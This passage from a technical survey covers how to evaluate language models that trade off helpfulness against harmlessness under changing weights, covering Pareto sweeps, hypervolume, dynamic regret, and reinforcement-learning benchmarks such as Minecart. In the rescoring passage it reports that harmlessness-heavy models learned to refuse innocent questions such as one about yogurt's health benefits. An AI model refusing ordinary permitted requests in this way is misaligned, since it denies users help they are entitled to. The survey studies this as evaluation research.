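| Weights set by the algorithm (GAPO, PAMA) | Not possible, because the method takes no weights | Not applicable | Yes, with a new reward model and a full run |
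| Merging parameters (rewarded soups, preference vectors) | Seconds, plus any search for good coefficients | Yes | Yes, by retraining only the harmlessness models |
| Combining predictions (MOD) | None, but every answer requires running all the models | Yes | Yes, by retraining only the harmlessness model |
| Preference-conditioned models (Controllable Preference Optimization, MO-ODPO) | A new line in the prompt | Yes, as weights or as requested levels | Only by retraining the whole model on new ratings or rewards |
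| Continued training | A shorter run, with a risk of forgetting | Not if fresh labels already reflect them | Yes, through fresh labels, though replayed old pairs resist it |
| Inferred weights | Enough new comparisons for an estimate, plus the cost of applying it | No | No, and it may mistake the change for a new weight |

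## Does following many fixed weights show that a model can follow a moving one?

Most of the evidence that a model can adjust its trade-off comes from fixed-weight sweeps, in which researchers test a range of weights one at a time and compare the answers. Nothing changes over time in such a test, but some researchers use it to draw conclusions about change. *One Model, Many Goals* (2026) begins with deployed assistants whose users, risks and constraints shift, then cites dense coverage of the Pareto front and good performance on unseen weights as support for "goal re-targeting" in use. Whether that inference holds depends on what changes and whether anyone tells the model.

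### How a sweep works

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, ran a typical sweep with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful prompts, and tested it as follows:

1. They chose 11 pairs of weights, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 0.1.
2. For each pair, they put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of the test prompts, and the model answered them.
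3. One reward model scored the answers for helpfulness and another scored them for harmlessness. The two averages gave one point for each pair of weights.
4. They plotted the 11 points and compared the resulting front with those of other methods.

If a method doesn't read weights from the prompt, the second step involves merging models in the chosen proportions or training a new one.

One prompt asked which animals the user could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, turkeys and larger game. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

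Other sweeps use fewer settings. *MATO* (2026) varies the weight between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests most methods at 11 settings, but tests multi-objective RLHF, which needs a training run for each setting, at only five.

### What hypervolume measures

Researchers usually summarize a front by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all the outcomes that at least one point on the front matches or beats, down to a chosen reference point $r_{\text{ref}}$:

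$$\mathrm{HV} = \text{area}\left(\bigcup_i\, [\,r_{\text{ref}},\, r_i\,]\right)$$

Each $[r_{\text{ref}}, r_i]$ is the rectangle between the reference point and one of the model's results. Policies A, B and C from the earlier example scored (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the reference point is (0, 0), the area covered by their rectangles can be split into three strips. C contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, B adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and A adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the hypervolume is 0.65.

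The hypervolume formula doesn't include the requested weights. Suppose a model gives answer A when the weight on helpfulness is 0.8, B at 0.5 and C at 0.2, and each is the best choice for its weight. A second model swaps A and C, so it is most cautious when the developer wants it to be most helpful. Both models have a hypervolume of 0.65, but the average weighted score is 0.77 for the first and 0.57 for the second.

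A model that ignores the weights can do even better. If it always scores 0.85 on both objectives, its hypervolume is 0.72. A developer might reasonably prefer this model, since it beats the other two at every weight in the example. But its hypervolume reflects general quality and would stay the same if the developer's priorities changed.

The result also depends on the evaluator's choices. With the reference point at (0.4, 0.4), A and C add no area, so a model stuck at B scores the same as one that tracks perfectly. Lee and colleagues put the reference point slightly below the worst scores of all the methods they compared, so adding one bad method can change every method's hypervolume. Testing fewer settings can also lower the hypervolume. Without B, the other two policies cover an area of only 0.56. Multi-objective RLHF may therefore have been at a disadvantage in the study by He and colleagues,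 because it had five points and the other methods had 11.

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, found that agents that did not use the weights could still outperform one that received them. They used three video games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the agent earned separate rewards for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once. One agent received the weights as an input. A second trained on the same weighted rewards but couldn't see the weights, and a third trained on the plain sum of the rewards. The researchers tested the first agent at 30 weight settings and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each weight and the reward it was supposed to increase. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls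 as the other rises.

| Game | Hypervolume, plain sum | Hypervolume, weights hidden | Hypervolume, weights visible | Rank correlations for the agent that saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.118 | **0.428** | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Snake | **1.168** | 0.310 | 1.021 | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |
| Team battle game | **1.330** | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |

The steerable agent had the highest hypervolume only in Tetris. In the battle game, the agent trained on the plain sum came close to the maximum possible hypervolume of about 1.331. One way of playing was therefore nearly the best on all three objectives, so there was little trade-off to steer.

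The correlations also show failures that a single average would hide. In Snake, the agent responded well to the weight on avoiding death, but raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains lowered the reward it earned from eating them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with how they designed that reward. An assistant could similarly become more cautious on request but not more helpful.

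### Do the answers match the requested weights?

He and colleagues measured both hypervolume and the order of the results. They trained a preference-conditioned model with their method, MOC, and tested it on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They ranked the results by their balance between the two rewards and used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the order of the requested weights. A value of 1 means that every pair of settings is in the right order.

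MOC had a tau of 1.00 and the highest hypervolume, 10.22. Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024 that writes target reward values into the prompt, came second on hypervolume with 9.26 but had the lowest tau, at 0.91. Rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models, had a hypervolume of 8.91 and a tau of 0.96, which means that one of the 55 pairs formed by its 11 settings was in the wrong order. Multi-objective RLHF also had a tau of 1.00, but it had only five settings. Five settings in random order would give that score one time in 120, compared with about one in 40 million for 11 settings.

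A model's scores can be in perfect order even if the model moved too little. Suppose that as the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, a model's helpfulness falls from 0.71 to 0.70 to 0.69 and its harmlessness rises from 0.69 to 0.70 to 0.71. Its tau is 1, but at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 its weighted score is only 0.71, compared with 0.80 for policy A.

To track a moving weight, a model must score well at each weight when the developer requests it. Lee and colleagues measured this directly by averaging the weighted score across the 11 settings. They compared five methods on a summarization task that traded a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the original post. Panacea, which builds the weights into the model's architecture, had the lowest hypervolume (0.79) but the highest average weighted score (0.67). These two objectives barely conflict, though, so the task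 involved less of a trade-off than balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. On BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues' own method came first on both measures.

Prompting a model to follow weights seems to work poorly if it hasn't been trained to do so. *MATO* reports that putting weights in the prompt without further training gave good scores but badly distributed fronts, so some changes in weight had little effect on the balance. Lee and colleagues similarly found that their model's answers barely changed when they gave it such prompts before preference training.

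Changing one setting can also affect qualities that the sweep doesn't measure. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to change particular attributes of a text, such as its reading difficulty, and found that other attributes changed as well. Prompt engineering and reinforcement learning helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem. A sweep scored by only two reward models could fail to show that an assistant becomes curt or evasive as its harmlessness score rises.

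### Why some weights work better than others

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* describes two reasons why models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness respond unevenly to weights. The "optimization gap" arises because one set of parameters has to serve every weight. An update for a weight of 0.8 can undo part of an update for 0.2, and the model's behaviour becomes fragmented across the range. The "geometric gap" arises because the front bends inward, so a weighted sum can't select some of the best compromises. In the experiments, fixing only one gap was not enough.

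The proposed remedy combines meta-learning with a different way of scoring the compromise. *One Model, Many Goals* takes a similar approach. Its method, MERIDIAN, adapts the model to each sampled weight separately and then combines the adapted parameters, so that updates for different weights interfere less with each other. It replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score on each objective:

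$$\min_{\pi}\; \max\big\{\,w\,(z_{\text{help}} - \text{helpful}),\;\; (1-w)\,(z_{\text{harmless}} - \text{harmless})\,\big\}$$

Suppose both ideal scores $z$ are 0.9 and policy B is at (0.6, 0.6), where no weighted sum could select it. At $w = 0.5$, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.15 for B and 0.25 for both A and C, so the formula selects B, as it does for any weight between about 0.38 and 0.62. A developer who gradually lowered the weight would therefore move from A to the balanced policy B, and then to C.

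This also changes what a weight means. B still has a lower weighted sum than A and C at $w = 0.5$, so a sweep scored by weighted sum would penalize MERIDIAN for doing what it was designed to do. He et al. use another definition, in which the rewards themselves should come close to the weights. They illustrate it with a game about fishing and gathering wood, and criticize ordinary weighted-sum training because one resource often dominates. But if each extra log always means one fewer fish, gathering only wood is the correct response under the weighted-sum definition to any weight on wood above 0.5. An evaluator has to choose a definition before deciding whether a model followed the weight.

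Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, repeatedly checks which weights currently produce the lowest weighted scores and draws more training examples from that region. Other methods draw weights from a distribution that stays fixed throughout training. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 10.59, against 9.48 for the next best method, Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models. At the setting with the lowest weighted score, MAESTRO scored 0.76 and Bone Soups 0.41.

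The best fixed distribution of training weights depended on the objectives. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, concentrating the weights near 0.5 worked best of three options for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. A model could therefore look steerable in one test but respond poorly when the target weights drift into a range that training rarely covered.

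But a low score at a weight doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs more practice there. With policies A, B and C, the best possible score is 0.80 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 but only 0.70 at 0.5. A method that prioritizes low scores would concentrate on 0.5 even if the model already gave the best answer there. For tracking, the model's distance from the best possible score matters more than the score itself.

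A sweep's results also apply only to the model and training set-up tested. MO-ODPO, the prompt-based method, produced a wide front on Google's PaLM 2 models but barely responded to the weights when Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on LLaMA-2-7B. They attribute the collapse to their set-up, which used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and adds a small set of parameters to the model.

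### When a sweep is enough

Suppose a developer announces each new weight in the prompt and nothing else changes. A preference-conditioned model then answers a request at $w = 0.5$ in the same way whether the weight was 0.8 yesterday or has been 0.5 all year. If $s(w)$ is the gap between the best available score at a weight and the model's score there, its expected total shortfall over a series of requests is

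$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_t s(w_t)$$

A sweep measures the model's score at each weight, so it supplies almost everything in this formula. If the gaps are 0.02 at a weight of 0.8, 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.2, one request at each weight gives a total gap of 0.08, in any order. There is no adaptation lag, and simulating drift on this model would repeat the sweep with the weights in a different order.

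The same reasoning applies to merged models and to methods that combine several models' predictions, if the developer updates the formula as soon as the weight changes. In these cases, the inference in *One Model, Many Goals* is sound.

One uncertainty is that a new weight may fall between the tested ones. He and colleagues gave MOC four random sets of weights that it had not seen in training and found no obvious loss of performance. The training weights included both extremes, so the new ones always lay between familiar values. Another uncertainty is the best available score, which researchers have to estimate from the strongest model they have. Lee and colleagues used a separately trained model for each weight as their standard, but their single model sometimes did better than those models.

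Memory can also delay a model's response to new weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from equal priority on quick drops and multiple lines to rotation alone. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, but its rewards took a short time to catch up because part of its network carries information from one step to the next. This was a single illustrative game, but something similar could plausibly happen in a long conversation, where an assistant's earlier refusals are still in its context after the weights change. Sweeps normally start a new conversation for each setting, so they would miss this effect.

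### When a sweep tells a developer little

If nobody announces the new weight, the developer has to infer it from users' choices or complaints. Suppose users' true weight on helpfulness falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but the system prompt still says 0.8. A model that follows its prompt perfectly keeps giving policy A and scores 0.50, when C would score 0.80, while a model that ignores the prompt and always gives B scores 0.70. The steerable model does worse because it follows an outdated instruction, although it would easily outscore the other in a sweep. The result depends on how quickly and accurately the system estimates the weight, which a sweep doesn't test.

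A new standard of harm causes a different problem. Lee and colleagues came close to testing one when they rescored the answers from their sweeps with reward models not used in training. On the Anthropic data, models with a high weight on harmlessness had learned to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals good harmlessness scores, but the new one penalized them. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives.

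Under the new standard, these models became less harmless when asked to be more harmless. MAESTRO still had the best front under the new scorers, while Rewards-in-Context, which had learned to reproduce particular values of the old scores, did much worse. On BeaverTails, where most refusals were appropriate, the old and new scores didn't conflict in this way. Rescoring takes little compute and shows how existing behaviour fares under a new standard, but the models had no chance to adapt to that standard.

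A model might adopt a new standard from a written description. Lee and colleagues put a short definition of each objective in the prompt and tested whether a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could respond to weights on humour and helpfulness instead. Its answers covered four to five times the range that the same prompts produced in the model before preference training. This is encouraging, but their measure of humour gives higher scores to short, casual replies, and training on harmlessness may already have taught the model to give shorter answers. A new rule that allows explaining locks but not other burglary advice would require a more precise change.

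A sweep also doesn't show that a model can track a changing weight through retraining, because every run in a sweep of multi-objective RLHF begins from the same starting model. A developer who has used a weight of 0.8 for a year and now wants 0.5 may prefer to continue from the current model, which could have forgotten things that a fresh run would preserve. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 can then produce a different model from going from 0.2 to 0.5.

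The sweep gives a rough idea of how long it takes to train a model from scratch for a new weight. Lee and colleagues' 11 runs took 102 hours on one graphics processor, or about nine hours each. To find out whether continued training would work as well, a researcher would have to train one model through a sequence of targets and compare it at each step with a model trained from scratch for the same target.

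## How is tracking scored?

Training one model through a sequence of targets gives a score at every step. The usual ways of summarizing those scores can rank the same models in opposite orders, and a model that never changes can come first on several of them.

### Dynamic regret over ten steps

In symbols, dynamic regret is the sum of the model's shortfalls at each step:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(S^{*}_{w_t} - S_{w_t}(\pi_t)\big)$$

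Here $T$ is the number of steps, $w_t$ is the weight on helpfulness at step $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the model at that step. $S^{*}_{w_t}$ is the highest weighted score any available policy gets at that weight.

Suppose the weight is 0.8 for four steps and then 0.2 for six. Policy A scores 0.80 before the change and 0.50 after it, policy B scores 0.70 throughout, and policy C scores 0.50 and then 0.80. The best available score is therefore 0.80 at every step. A model that always uses A loses 0.30 at each of the last six steps, for a regret of 1.8. A model that always uses the compromise B loses 0.10 at all ten steps, for a regret of 1.0. A third model adapts slowly, staying at A for two steps after the change and moving to B for two before it reaches C. It loses a total of 0.60 at A and 0.20 at B, for a regret of 0.8.

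The adapting model does best, but narrowly. If it took one more step to leave A, its regret would be 1.1 and the compromise would do better. If the weight keeps switching between 0.8 and 0.2, the adapting model loses 0.8 per switch and B loses 0.1 per step, so adapting is worthwhile only if the switches are more than eight steps apart. A developer whose training method is slow and whose target changes often may do better with a fixed compromise.

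An older measure, static regret, compares the model with the single fixed policy that scores best in hindsight. Over these ten steps that policy is B, with a total score of 7.0. The adapting model has a static regret of −0.2, and B has a static regret of zero even though it never responded to the change. Static regret can help check whether a method found a good compromise, but it can't show that the method tracked a changing trade-off.

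A total dynamic regret of 0.8 could come from eight mild shortfalls or a few severe ones, and a developer may care much more about the severe ones if they involve harmful answers. Calculating dynamic regret also requires the true weight and the best available score at every step. An experimenter who wrote the drift into the test knows the weight but still has to estimate the best score.

### Measures that start at the change

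Adaptation lag is the number of steps the model takes after a change to come close enough to the best available score. Post-change utility is the average weighted score in a window after each change. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) uses this measure for agents in simulated control tasks, along with the average weighted score over the whole run. Final-snapshot measures evaluate only the finished model.

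| Model | Dynamic regret | Lag until within 0.05 of the best score | Average score in the four steps after the change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.8 | Never gets there | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 1.0 | Never gets there | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always C | 1.2 | 0 steps | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| A, then B, then C | **0.8** | 4 steps | 0.60 | **0.80** |

The model stuck at C has the shortest lag and the highest post-change utility, and it ties for the highest final score. It achieves these results without adapting, because its fixed level of caution happened to suit the new target. Only dynamic regret includes the 0.30 it lost at each of the first four steps. Post-change utility also ranks B above the adapting model for any window of up to six steps, because the adapting model's advantage over B came before the change.

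The lag depends on the tolerance used to decide when a model has adapted. With a tolerance of 0.10 instead of 0.05, B counts as having adapted immediately, and the adapting model's lag falls from four steps to two. The lag also depends on the unit, because a method may need few training steps but thousands of new labels, which could take months to collect. If the weight drifts gradually, there is no obvious moment at which to start counting.

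Post-change utility has a different problem because some targets allow higher scores than others. If the weight goes from 0.8 to 0.5, a perfect tracker's score drops from 0.80 to 0.70 because no higher score is available. Subtracting the score at each step from the best available score corrects for this and turns the measure into average regret within the window.

For preference pairs, the final snapshot is usually reward accuracy, the share of test pairs that the finished model ranks correctly under the latest labels. This doesn't measure how long the model took to get there. It can also be high for a model that learned nothing new, because many pairs have the same label under both standards. Liu and Yan found so few conflict pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF that, if a test switched from helpfulness to safety labels, a model that perfectly predicted the old labels could still be right about 97.5 percent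 of the time. Accuracy on the pairs whose labels changed would be far more informative.

### How far did the target move?

A regret of 0.8 is hard to interpret without the path length, which is the total distance the target moves. In the ten-step example, the weight on helpfulness has a path length of 0.6. The path length would also be 0.6 if the weight fell in six steps of 0.1, although most methods would track that more easily.

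Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2026), in *Tracking Solutions of Time-Varying Variational Inequalities*, use a version that distinguishes the two cases. Variational inequalities are a class of mathematical problems that includes minimizing a convex (bowl-shaped) function and finding the equilibrium of some games. If $z_t^{*}$ is the solution at step $t$ and $z_t$ is the algorithm's guess, their definitions are

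$$\text{quadratic path length} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|z_t^{*} - z_{t-1}^{*}\|^2, \qquad \text{tracking error} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|z_t - z_t^{*}\|^2$$

Squaring makes one large jump count for more than several small ones of the same total size. A single drop of 0.6 has a quadratic path length of 0.36, while six drops of 0.1 have a total of 0.06.

Tracking error measures a policy's distance from the best solution instead of its lost score. If each policy is represented by its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the error is 1.30 for the model stuck at B and 1.26 for the adapting model. The two models differ less on tracking error than on regret because the adapting model spends two steps very far from C. Measuring the distance between language models' parameters would make little sense, since two networks with very different parameters can give nearly identical answers.

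Tracking error and dynamic regret are formally connected when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive constant $\mu$ in every direction. A guess at distance $d$ from the minimum then has a loss at least $\mu d^2/2$ above the minimum, so tracking error is at most $2/\mu$ times dynamic regret. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, $\mu$ is close to zero, and a model can be far from the best solution with almost no extra loss.

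An evaluator also has to decide whether to measure movement in the best policy or in the objective. When the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.65, the best policy stays at A. Margapuri and Teber (2026), in *PRAXIS*, instead measure the largest change in the objective's value for any fixed model. By that measure the target moves by 0.075, because A's weighted score falls from 0.80 to 0.725 and C's rises by the same amount. The path length of the best policy is the better guide to how much a model had to change.

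### Why each objective needs its own score

Suppose the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are 0.8 and 0.2, and further training raises helpfulness by 0.1 and lowers harmlessness by 0.4. The weighted score stays the same. If the weights later swap, the same change in behaviour lowers the weighted score by 0.30. An evaluator who recorded only weighted scores would see what looks like a sudden failure to adapt, although harmlessness fell before the weights changed. Recording the two scores separately shows when the drop happened and lets later evaluators apply different weights.

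Differences in scale can hide an objective even more thoroughly. *Time-Varying Multi-Objective Optimization* (Shafiei, Kungurtsev and Marecek, 2022) gives the example of two equally weighted costs, $1000x^2$ and $0.001(x-2)^2$. Minimizing the weighted sum puts $x$ almost exactly at zero, which is ideal for the first cost but far from the second's minimum at $x = 2$. Going from $x = 2$ to $x = 0$ removes a weighted cost of 2,000 and adds one of 0.002. If the second objective's target moved, the total would barely change, however badly the algorithm followed it.

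Shafiei and his co-authors therefore define dynamic regret separately for each objective, relative to the best possible result on that objective alone. This prevents a good result on one objective from hiding a poor result on another, but it is an awkward measure of tracking when the objectives conflict. In the ten-step example, a perfect tracker spends four steps at A and six at C. Compared with the highest available score of 0.9 on each objective, it loses a total of 3.0 in helpfulness and 2.0 in harmlessness. The model that stays at B loses 2.0 on each, so it appears to do better than the perfect tracker.

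A fairer comparison uses the helpfulness and harmlessness of the best policy for the current weight as the target. By the time the slowly adapting model reaches C, it has fallen short of the target by a total of 1.4 in harmlessness and exceeded it by 1.6 in helpfulness. Weighting the shortfall by 0.8 and subtracting the excess weighted by 0.2 gives the regret of 0.8 again. The totals also show that, for four steps, the model's answers were more helpful and less safe than the developer wanted.

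### How much history should a method use?

When a method infers the weight from recent choices or rewards, a longer history makes the estimate steadier but more out of date. Bui and Huynh bound the combined error.

Their model of drift moves the weights a fraction $\rho$ of the way toward some new set of weights at each step. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. If the weights stayed fixed, the expected error of an estimate from the last $L$ steps would be at most $a/\sqrt{L}$, where $a$ reflects how noisy the evidence is. Bui and Huynh assume this instead of proving it.
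2. The greatest possible distance between two sets of weights is $\sqrt{2}$, the distance from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. One step of drift therefore moves the weights by at most $\sqrt{2}\rho$.
3. Evidence that is $\ell$ steps old can be out of date by at most $\ell\sqrt{2}\rho$. The average age in a history of $L$ steps is $(L+1)/2$, so the average staleness is at most $(L+1)\rho/\sqrt{2}$.

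Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{error} \le \frac{a}{\sqrt{L}} + \frac{(L+1)\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The bound is lowest where its derivative with respect to $L$ is zero:

$$-\frac{a}{2L^{3/2}} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L^{*} = \left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}\,\rho}\right)^{2/3}$$

With $a = 1$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the best history length is about 79 steps.

| History length | Noise | Staleness | Bound on the error |
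|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.224 | 0.015 | 0.238 |
| 79 | 0.113 | 0.057 | **0.169** |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.213 | 0.271 |

With two objectives, a distance of 0.169 corresponds to an error of about 0.12 in the weight on helpfulness. If the drift is eight times faster, the best history length falls to about 20 steps and the lowest error doubles. Adding labels has diminishing returns, since four times as many per step would halve $a$ but reduce the error bound by only 37 percent.

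The bound describes the worst case, in which the weights move steadily in one direction at full speed. Weights that wander back and forth don't move as far overall, so a longer history would suit them better. The formula isn't much use for a rare, abrupt switch. A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 in a single step requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.75, which gives a best history of about one step, even though a long history would be fine for most of the run. Detecting the switch and discarding the older evidence makes more sense. In Bui and Huynh's experiments, relatively short histories mostly did best on the online measures.

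Errors of the same size in the estimated weight can lead to different amounts of regret. If the true weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.68, the method still picks A, the best policy, and has no regret. If the true weight is 0.62 and the estimate is 0.5, the method picks B, and the regret is only 0.01. Reporting both the weight error and the regret is useful because a method can infer the weight badly and still choose good answers, or infer it well and respond too slowly.

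The analysis also assumes that the history contains enough information to identify the weights. If it doesn't, or if a new definition of harm is distorting the estimate, collecting more of the same evidence won't help.

### What regret bounds can promise

A regret bound is a formula that regret provably can't exceed. Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, $T$, so that the average shortfall shrinks toward zero. A faster-moving target makes this harder to guarantee. Hadiji and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for convex functions, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T(P+1)}$, where $P$ is the ordinary path length. If the target moves by the same amount at every step, both $P$ and this lower limit grow in proportion to $T$.

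Their own guarantee applies to algorithms whose every update reduces the distance to the current solution by at least a fixed factor $q$, which is less than 1:

$$\text{tracking error} \le \frac{1}{(1-q)^2}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|z_t^{*}-z_{t-1}^{*}\|^2 + \frac{1}{1-q}\|z_1-z_1^{*}\|^2$$

Suppose the algorithm starts at the solution and each update halves its distance to the current solution. If the solution jumps once by 0.6, the bound is 1.44 and the actual error is 0.48. If it instead moves six times by 0.1, the bound falls to 0.24 and the actual error to about 0.19. The algorithm receives the full current problem after each guess, whereas a developer usually has a limited set of noisy labels. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model reduces the distance to the best policy this regularly.

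Path length overstates the difficulty of tracking a target that changes predictably. If an assistant should be more cautious during school terms and less cautious in the holidays, the path length grows every year and bounds based on it become useless. Hadiji and colleagues prove that an algorithm can still keep its tracking error low by learning the cycle, as long as it is given an upper limit on the cycle's length and the problem is strongly monotone, a condition similar to strong convexity.

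Shafiei and colleagues come closest to the general problem of several objectives that all change. At each step, their algorithm calculates a separate update for each objective, averages the updates with chosen shares, and repeats this $K$ times before new data arrive. Their bound on each objective's regret has the form

$$\text{Reg}_i \le (v_T + P_T + K\sigma_T)^2\left(\sum_{j}\frac{\|x_1 - x_{1,j}^{*}\|}{2\alpha C_j}\right)^2$$

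Here $v_T$ is the distance the algorithm's solution travels, and $P_T$ adds up the largest movement of any objective's best solution at each step. The term $\sigma_T$ measures how strongly the individual objectives still pull on the current solution. In the second factor, $x_1$ is the starting point, $x_{1,j}^{*}$ is the best initial solution for objective $j$, $C_j$ is a step size, and $\alpha$ is the smallest nonzero share. Giving any objective a very small nonzero share makes the bound much weaker.

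The result assumes convex objectives, slow changes and enough computing time for the $K$ updates. Even then, it gives only a weak guarantee when goals conflict. At a compromise such as B, helpfulness and harmlessness still pull in different directions, so $\sigma_T$ keeps growing even if the target doesn't move. The bound depends on the square of $\sigma_T$, so it can grow much faster than the regret.

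The formula also wrongly gives a regret bound of zero if the algorithm starts at a point that is ideal for every objective, because the second factor is then zero however far the targets later move. This error seems to come from the last step of the proof, which replaces a sum with a product. The list of things that affect regret is more useful than the exact bound.

### Does refreshing the reference model help?

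Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, examine how an old reference model can hold a DPO policy back after the target changes. Their method, EvoDPO, periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model. (Time-discounted DPO also comes with a regret bound.)

A small example shows why refreshing the reference could matter. Suppose the reference gives A-style answers 98 percent of the time and C-style answers 2 percent of the time. The weight on helpfulness then drops to 0.2, so C scores 0.30 higher than A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of C by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, which raises its share to 29 percent. If the reference stays fixed, the share stays at 29 percent and regret is about 0.21 at every step. If the new policy becomes the next reference, the share rises to 89 percent at the second step and 99 percent at the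 third. Over six steps, total regret is about 1.28 with the fixed reference and 0.25 with the refreshed one.

Jeon and colleagues split regret into two parts. Reference-induced bias is the loss that the penalty would cause even if the method knew the true scores. Learning error is the further loss from estimating those scores. Their estimate uses the last $W$ comparisons, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, ignoring constant factors, the regret is at most

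$$R_T \lesssim W V_T + \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}}\sqrt{\log(T/\delta)} + \frac{T}{W} + V_T$$

$V_T$ is the total movement of the parameters that determine the scores. A longer window increases the first term and reduces the next two, which is again the trade-off between noise and staleness. The last term comes from the refreshed reference. If $V_T$ stays constant over a longer run and $W$ grows as $T^{2/3}$, the average shortfall falls roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many steps.

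Jeon and colleagues state that their proof isn't an end-to-end guarantee for fine-tuning a language model. It covers a finite set of actions whose scores are linear in known features. It leaves out the test that EvoDPO applies before accepting a new reference, and assumes the comparisons are varied enough to reveal the scores.

The proof also assumes that the best action leads every other action by a fixed margin at all times. This fails if a weight slides gradually from 0.8 to 0.2, because A and B tie when the weight reaches 0.6, and B and C tie when it reaches 0.4. Under the margin assumption, the best action can change only when the target jumps far enough, which rules out the gradual shifts in the trade-off that a developer might most want to follow.

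The proof also requires every action to keep some minimum probability, but repeatedly refreshing the reference can make an action's probability very low. This can slow the model's response to the next change, even if refreshing helped it follow the last one. After six refreshed steps in the example, the odds against an A-style answer are about 1.3 million to one. If the weight then returned to 0.8, the model would need five more steps before A was again the more likely answer.

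The experiments don't settle whether refreshing the reference helps with drift. In one, a language model with one billion parameters wrote programs for a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose rewards shifted over time. A simulator ran the programs and supplied the preference labels. On a scale where zero means no regret, the average score across ten runs was −0.5023 with either a fixed or a refreshed reference. The full system, which added larger models to suggest improvements and supervise training, reached −0.4993. Refreshing did help on other tasks. But even in the bandit test, the standard that the language model had to learn stayed the same as the rewards drifted, because the simulator always labelled the program with lower regret as the better one.

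## What have benchmarks with changing objectives shown in reinforcement learning and optimization?

Researchers in reinforcement learning were testing agents on changing objectives years before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their agents control toy carts and simulated robots, where practice takes few resources and the experimenter sets all the rewards and weights. These tests show which methods keep up with changing weights under favourable conditions. Some also contain design mistakes that a language-model benchmark could easily repeat.

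### Changing prices in Minecart

Natarajan and Tadepalli introduced the dynamic-weights setting in 2005. In this setting, an agent's score is a weighted sum of several rewards, and the weights change while the agent is learning. For example, if fuel becomes more expensive, a faster journey may no longer be worth the extra fuel.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) describes how the 2005 method works. Whenever the weights change, the agent stores its current policy and the reward that policy earns on each objective. It then picks the stored policy that scores highest under the new weights and continues learning from it. If the agent had stored policies A and C from the earlier example and the weight on helpfulness became 0.3, A would score 0.55 and C would score 0.75, so the agent would resume learning from C. This worked much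 better than starting from scratch, but the method needs a table covering every situation the agent can meet, which is only possible in very small problems.

Abels and colleagues built a harder test called Minecart. The agent sees an image of a cart, a base and five mines that contain two kinds of ore. It drives to a mine, digs, and returns to the base to sell its load. It receives separate rewards for each kind of ore and for fuel use, and the weights on these rewards represent current prices. The default version has seven ranges of prices, each with its own best policy. If fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing.

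Their agent, the conditioned network, receives the prices as an input, much as a preference-conditioned language model does. It predicts the future reward on every objective for each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest weighted total. It learns by replaying stored experience, updating its predictions each time under both the current prices, which help it adapt, and a random earlier set, which helps it retain what it learned before. Abels and colleagues also added a second memory that keeps episodes (complete attempts at the task) with very different results, because an agent that has pursued one ore for a long time has little recent experience of the other.

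They tested two price schedules. In one, prices jumped to new random values every 50,000 steps. In the other, prices moved gradually to a random target over 10 episodes, then toward another. The table gives the average regret per episode over 10 runs, where a perfect agent would score zero.

| Agent | Sudden jumps | Sudden jumps, with varied memory | Gradual changes | Gradual changes, with varied memory |
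|---|---|---|---|---|
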